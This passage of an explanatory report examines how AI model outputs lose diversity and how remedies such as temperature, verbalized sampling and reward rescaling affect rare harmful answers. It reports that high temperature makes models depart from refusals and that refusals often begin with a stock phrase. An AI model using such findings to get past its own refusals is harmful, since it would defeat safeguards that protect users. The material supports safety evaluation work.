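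They explain more convincingly why a model asked to answer as a blind person answers as sighted people imagine a blind person would. Text that mentions a blind person is often written by someone who can see, while blind authors seldom mention their blindness when they write about other things, so even a model that learned the training text perfectly would make this error. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Across the four models, answers about what it is like to have impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to insiders' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. Neither a different loss nor a higher temperature would fix this, because the error comes from who wrote the training text that mentions blindness.

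Replacing a real survey with simulated responses is a fairness problem when the survey would have given these groups a voice. It is also a safety problem if the survey served as a safety check. Suppose 4% of customers cannot open a new medicine bottle in an emergency. A test with 200 real people would include about eight of them. If a model gives each synthetic customer the most common answer for their profile, and the profiles don't mention grip strength, the company will find no customers who can't open the bottle, however many it simulates.

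Wang and colleagues accept some uses of synthetic respondents, such as pilot studies that will be followed up with real participants. They also found that companies don't need demographic labels if they only want a wide range of reactions. With most of the models, random personal descriptions, such as owning a cat called George, produced the widest range.

### Training on model output

Text from today's models ends up in the training data of later ones. This can remove rare cases even if every model copies its data faithfully.

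Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 human answers, draws 1,000 answers from it to train the next model, and keeps repeating this. Each model reproduces the proportions in its own data exactly. An answer that one person in a thousand gives is absent from the first sample with probability

$$0.999^{1000}\approx0.37,$$

and once it is absent, no later model can produce it. After ten rounds it has disappeared in about 84% of cases. Overall diversity hardly changes in that time. Each round lowers the chance that two answers differ by one part in 1,000 on average, which adds up to only 1% over the ten rounds. A developer who monitored the collision ratio would miss the loss.

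Larger samples slow this process, but they don't help if each model also sharpens its output. Suppose a population answers "Name a tree" with oak 60% of the time, pine 30% and birch 10%, and each model learns its data perfectly but generates text at a temperature of 0.5. After three rounds, 99.6% of the answers are oak, and fewer than one in a million are birch.

Mixing in human answers stops the decline in diversity but does not restore the original proportions. The table shows what the models eventually learn if each training set combines new human answers with the previous model's sharpened output.

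| Human share of the data | Oak | Pine | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 77% | 17% | 5% |
| 100% | 60% | 30% | 10% |

An answer's share of the training data can't fall below its frequency among people multiplied by the fraction of the data that comes from people. Human data can also bring back an answer that was lost by chance. In the case with 1,000 examples per round, if 100 of them are replaced with new human answers, a lost answer that one person in a thousand would give has about a 10% chance of returning each round.

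Keeping old data also helps. If the developer adds 1,000 model answers each round instead of replacing the earlier ones, and nothing sharpens the output, the expected loss of diversity over any number of rounds is smaller than the loss from a single round of replacement. Every answer in the original human data also stays in the collection. With sharpening, the collection still narrows as the human share shrinks, but more slowly than with replacement.

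Losing birch from a list of trees is harmless. But when a model is used as a safeguard, the same kind of loss may stop it from recognising a rare case it should flag, such as an unusual symptom or a new kind of fraud.

Developers filter their data and don't train on random samples of raw output, so these figures show how the mechanism works but not how fast it operates. OpenAI's goblins are a real case of a model's habit entering later training data, though a faulty reward started that habit. Sourati and colleagues expect AI-written text online to make language steadily less varied, but did not test this. Human text to mix into the training data may also become harder to find. The detector they used is reliable for fully AI-written text, but nobody has systematically tested it on text that people and models wrote together.

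In the evidence available so far, most of the model families that Wright and colleagues tested came to make more varied claims between 2022 and 2025, even as AI-written text spread across the web.

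## When is a narrower range safer, and can variety be restored without its risks?

Developers narrow a model's answers partly on purpose. A base model imitates every kind of text it has seen, including threats, false medical advice and rambling, and developers tune it to make such answers rare. Returning to the base model would restore its errors along with its variety. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compares the base and aligned versions of Llama-3-8B on ten answers per request. The base model's answers were 3.15 times as diverse, but the aligned model's scored 5.95 times as high for quality. A useful remedy would bring back the good answers while keeping the harmful ones rare.

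### Rare answers at scale

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a harmful answer each time it responds. Over a million requests, the expected number of harmful answers is 10, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.99995.$$

A company that tried 10,000 requests before release would have a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer. It would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one.

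Narrowing the distribution can make rare harmful answers much rarer. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 responses and one standard safe answer otherwise, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds and lowers the harmful answer's probability to 1 in 10 billion. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds and raises the probability to 1 in 317. But narrowing only helps if the most likely answer is safe. If the harmful answer starts with a probability of 60%, a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 69%.

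The risk also differs between requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write $p_i$ for the chance that request $i$ produces a harmful answer, so the chance of at least one among $n$ requests is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If 900,000 requests carry no risk and the other 100,000 each carry a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of harmful answers is again 10. The few requests with the highest $p_i$ often account for most of the danger, and a small test may not include them.

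Jones and colleagues forecast these high values from a few hundred test requests. In their tests, the logarithm of the highest probability shrank by a roughly constant factor each time the number of requests rose tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing harm and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the logarithm has shrunk by a third. At that rate, the riskiest of 10,000 requests would have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

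Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 requests predicted the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests to within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases. The method also depends on test requests resembling real ones. OpenAI has tried to ensure this by simulating real use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the simulation loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

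Checking only one answer per request can miss a lot of risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models that developers had tuned for safety. The table compares one answer, built by choosing the most probable token at each step, with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

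| Model | Requests where the single answer was harmful | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures depend on the judge model that labelled the answers. If it wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of perfectly safe requests would appear to fail. Olmo's result suggests the judge makes mistakes less often than that, at least on answers like Olmo's.

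Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also built a cheaper estimate. They altered each model's internal activations to make an unsafe version $q$, sampled $k$ answers from it, and corrected for the difference from the original model $p$:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time and the original gives the same answer once in 10,000 attempts, each harmful sample counts as 1/5,000, and the average comes out at 1/10,000. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. It also showed that innocent rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude.

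Low temperature reduces inconsistency but does not remove it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measures how often a model switches between refusing and complying when given the same prompt again. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), safety failures also rose steadily with temperature, from about 5.5% at temperature 0.

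*HarmProfile* (2026) concludes that alignment may make harmful content less severe without reducing its range of topics much. Most of the leading models tested could still produce harmful content across a broad range of scenarios, and the models with the most harmful content also tended to have the most varied. The study's two measures of harmfulness agreed only moderately (correlation 0.41), so the rankings of individual models are uncertain.

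### Where variety is wanted

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types by which differences between answers a user would find meaningful. The table gives five of their examples, plus a last row that is not one of their types but matters most for safety.

| Request | What should stay the same | What may usefully vary |
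|---|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | The answer | Nothing important |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | The answer | The method |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country | Correctness | The country |
| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The facts | Which achievements the answer stresses |
| Tell me a riddle | Very little | Subject, style and structure |
| How do I make a nerve agent? | The refusal | The wording, and any offer of safe help |

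*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes the resulting conflict between safety, where uniform output is treated as a sign of reliable alignment, and representation, where it is treated as erasure. It cites evidence that reward models trained for safety give lower scores to African American English. A model tuned with such rewards would lose harmless variety, including this dialect, along with the harmful kind.

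Jain and colleagues tested a way to vary answers only where variety helps. The model first classifies the request, then receives an instruction suited to that type, such as solving a problem by different methods or changing a story's genre. The researchers collected five answers per request. On questions with one right answer, higher temperatures and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With the task-specific instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave the same answer each time they were asked one of these questions. On maths problems, the instructions produced two to three different methods.

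The loss of quality depended on how the researchers measured quality and diversity. When they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality by a reward model, GPT-4o's more varied answers scored much worse on quality. The trade-off nearly disappeared when they counted meaningful differences and had judge models grade each answer from 1 to 5 against a checklist for that request. A general reward model may give unusual answers lower scores because they are unusual, but a five-point scale may miss small losses of quality. Quality fell more noticeably in open models, which classified about half of the requests correctly, compared with 85% for the commercial models.

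Jain and colleagues did not measure harmful output. Their classification could fail on a request for a story in which a chemist explains how to make a weapon, because the request is for creative writing that contains dangerous information. A developer using this method would need to check for harm before asking the model for more varied versions.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the easiest setting to change, but it can't select the good part of the range. An answer's new probability depends on how likely it was before, not on whether it was any good. Suppose a model chooses between three complete answers:

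| Answer | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and usual | 99.96% | 98% | 85% |
| Good but unusual | 0.04% | 1.9% | 12% |
| Harmful | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 2.7% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the unusual good answer about 6 times as likely and the harmful one 27 times as likely. The harmful answer gains more because it was rarer. The more tuning has suppressed an answer, the more a higher temperature multiplies its probability.

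*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* cites evidence that a higher temperature adds more incoherence than novelty to longer texts. The gain can also be small. Jang and colleagues found that, on 20 survey questions, a temperature of 1.5 brought GPT-4o's answers only 0.015 closer to the real distribution on a scale from 0 to 1, while shuffling the options and rewording the questions brought them 0.11 closer.

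*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) directly measures the effect of high temperature on safety, using prompts that a model refuses when it always picks the most probable token. At temperature 2, 43% of samples departed from the usual refusal within four tokens, and about half of those (roughly a fifth of all samples) no longer began like any known refusal. These were not necessarily all harmful, since some may have been nonsense or may have refused later in the response.

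The paper's remedy includes a safeguard that is easier to build because refusals tend to start the same way. Of 91 refusals by a Qwen2.5 model, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I". The program generates the first few tokens without randomness, keeps them if they look like a refusal, and otherwise samples at high temperature.

For prompts that the models answered harmlessly without randomness, 0.72% to 1.40% of the samples at temperature 2 were harmful. The study calls this a low risk, but if the same rates held for ordinary requests, a million of them would produce 7,200 to 14,000 harmful answers.

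### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt so that the user asks, for example, for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical reply to this request is a varied set, so a model that favours typical replies can still give different jokes.

They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes. In the table, diversity is the average difference in meaning between answers, and quality is a judge model's score. Both run from 0 to 100.

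| | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems: quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories: diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories: quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes: diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes: quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

People also rated the answers as more varied. Their average rating for jokes, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 1.83 with single answers to 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with probabilities.

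Asking for a list without probabilities produces between 59% and 89% of the gain in the table. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalized sampling performs about the same as asking for all possible answers, or worse. When asked for 100 answers to simple questions in that study, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities, at 93.8% compared with 92.4%.

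Having models state probabilities helps more when the proportions matter. Zhang and colleagues asked models to name US states and compared the results with how often each name occurs in a large collection of web text. The KL divergence from those frequencies was 0.44 for a plain list, which counts every state equally, and 0.12 to 0.13 when GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities.

Quality falls slightly on average, but the change varies between models. GPT-4.1's poems scored 4.9 points lower and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scored 9.1 points higher, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the judge. Accuracy on 300 factual questions was 33%, compared with 31% for single answers. The 33% covers only the answer the model rated most likely, so a user who picked one of the five at random might get a wrong answer more often.

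Of the remedies for mode collapse discussed here, only verbalized sampling has a reported direct safety test. Zhang and colleagues gave 353 harmful prompts to six models. The models refused 98.22% of the time when asked for one answer, and between 97.45% and 97.91% of the time with three versions of verbalized sampling. These differences are smaller than the variation Zhang and colleagues report, and they conclude that the method does not reduce safety.

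The same figures are less reassuring as failure rates. Failures to refuse rose from 1.78% to 2.55% with the basic version, a 43% increase that may be due to chance. A test this size also can't detect a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Users can increase diversity further by requesting only answers with a probability below some threshold, but the published results don't include a separate refusal rate for this setting.

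Verbalized sampling can also widen the range of wrong answers. In a test of generating training data, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but incorrect solutions to school maths problems. It followed the instruction 34% of the time when asked directly, and 89% of the time when it reasoned step by step and gave several solutions with probabilities. The researchers wanted incorrect solutions, but the same prompt could help someone produce many versions of a false claim.

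### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

Soft preference learning changes the tuning itself. Slocum and colleagues give variety its own weight, $\alpha$, and leave $\beta$ to control only how close the model stays to the reference model. The new optimum is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha},$$

which is the ordinary optimum with every probability raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split among raters with $\beta=0.1$, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers the majority answer's probability from 98% to 88%, and setting it to 1 restores the original split.

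The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ works like a temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, so a few unlikely tokens can ruin a text. In the paper's example, one of two stories written at temperature 1.4 breaks down into fragments of code, while two stories from a model with $\alpha/\beta=2$ remain readable.

Slocum and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature on all nine pairs, and beat methods that exclude unlikely tokens on six. Quality still fell as diversity rose. Soft preference learning solved 10% more of the hardest school maths problems than ordinary DPO when each model had 128 attempts, but ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

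The main experiments do not measure harmful output separately. One quality score comes from a reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, but the average score can stay high while a rare harmful answer becomes more common. In theory, at $\alpha/\beta=2$, a harmful answer that was 10 billion times less likely than the usual refusal would become only 100,000 times less likely. The refusal would still be the most likely reply, because the ranking of answers stays the same, but the expected number of harmful answers over a million requests would rise from 0.0001 to 10.

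### Rewarding rare good answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps a rare correct answer rare, even when it earns the same reward as a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues rescale the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to every group of high-reward answers. The formula for the optimum shows how this can work. For answers above a chosen quality threshold, replace the reward by

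$$r'(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The extra term cancels the reference probability, so good answers with equal rewards become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report that diversity and performance improved in both language models and models that design molecules, while solution quality remained high. These results do not address harmful output.

The threshold can keep bad answers from becoming more likely, but only if the reward is right. Suppose 100 answers earn full marks, including a harmful one that the reward model has scored wrongly. If the harmful answer had 1 in 100,000 of their combined probability under the reference model, ordinary tuning would keep its share the same. The rescaled reward would raise it to 1 in 100. Developers who remove the reference model's influence to make unusual good answers more likely also lose its protection against rare harmful answers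 that the reward model scores too highly.

Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, targets a different cause: models get more practice on common answers during training. The program samples a group of answers and divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the group. If 12 of 16 attempts reach one correct solution and 4 reach another, each of the 12 gets a weight of $1/0.75=1.33$ and each of the 4 gets $1/0.25=4$, so both solutions have a total weight of 16.

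The gains were large on three reasoning tasks with many valid solutions. The table gives the share of all valid solutions that each model found.

| Task | Ordinary training | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible causal structures | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 32% | 90% |
| Finding logical rules for genetic data | 10% | 61% |

In a drug-design test limited to 10,000 evaluations, the method found 1,580 different molecules above a demanding quality threshold, compared with 418 for the standard method. But the results depend on the settings. On the first reasoning task, the share ranged from 18% to 44% as the researchers changed the group size and the cap on the scaling. The method also does not work directly with PPO, which relies on a critic's predictions instead of counting how often each answer occurs.

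Without a KL penalty, the method trains the model toward giving each answer a probability proportional to its reward. This is risky when many bad answers earn a small reward. If one good answer earns 1 and 100 bad ones earn 0.1 each, the bad answers together receive 91% of the probability. Giving bad answers a reward of exactly 0 avoids this problem.

Sinha and colleagues did not test for harmful output, but they warn that more diversity can preserve undesirable answers if the reward does not penalise them enough. They recommend toxicity filters for molecules and constraints on harmful and false answers for language models.

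### Training on the people the model should resemble

If narrow training data causes the loss of diversity, developers can replace or supplement that data. When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models on real people's survey answers, diversity reached the human level without a loss of accuracy. Unlike raising the temperature, this method can also reduce diversity where a model has too much.

Their survey and code results measure how well models match people, not how often they cause harm. A model that matches its target perfectly also reproduces the target's bad answers. If one human reply in 1,000 is abusive, the model will produce about 1,000 abusive replies in a million. More data from the same population would only bring the model closer to the human rate.

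Developers can instead choose a different target for each kind of request. They can train on the full range of people's opinions for a survey, on many good stories for a writing request, and on refusals for a request for help building a weapon. Likelihood training would teach the model variety in the first two cases and consistency in the third. Fine-tuning on opinions or stories might still weaken refusals the model learned earlier, so developers would need to repeat the safety tests with enough samples per request to find rare failures.
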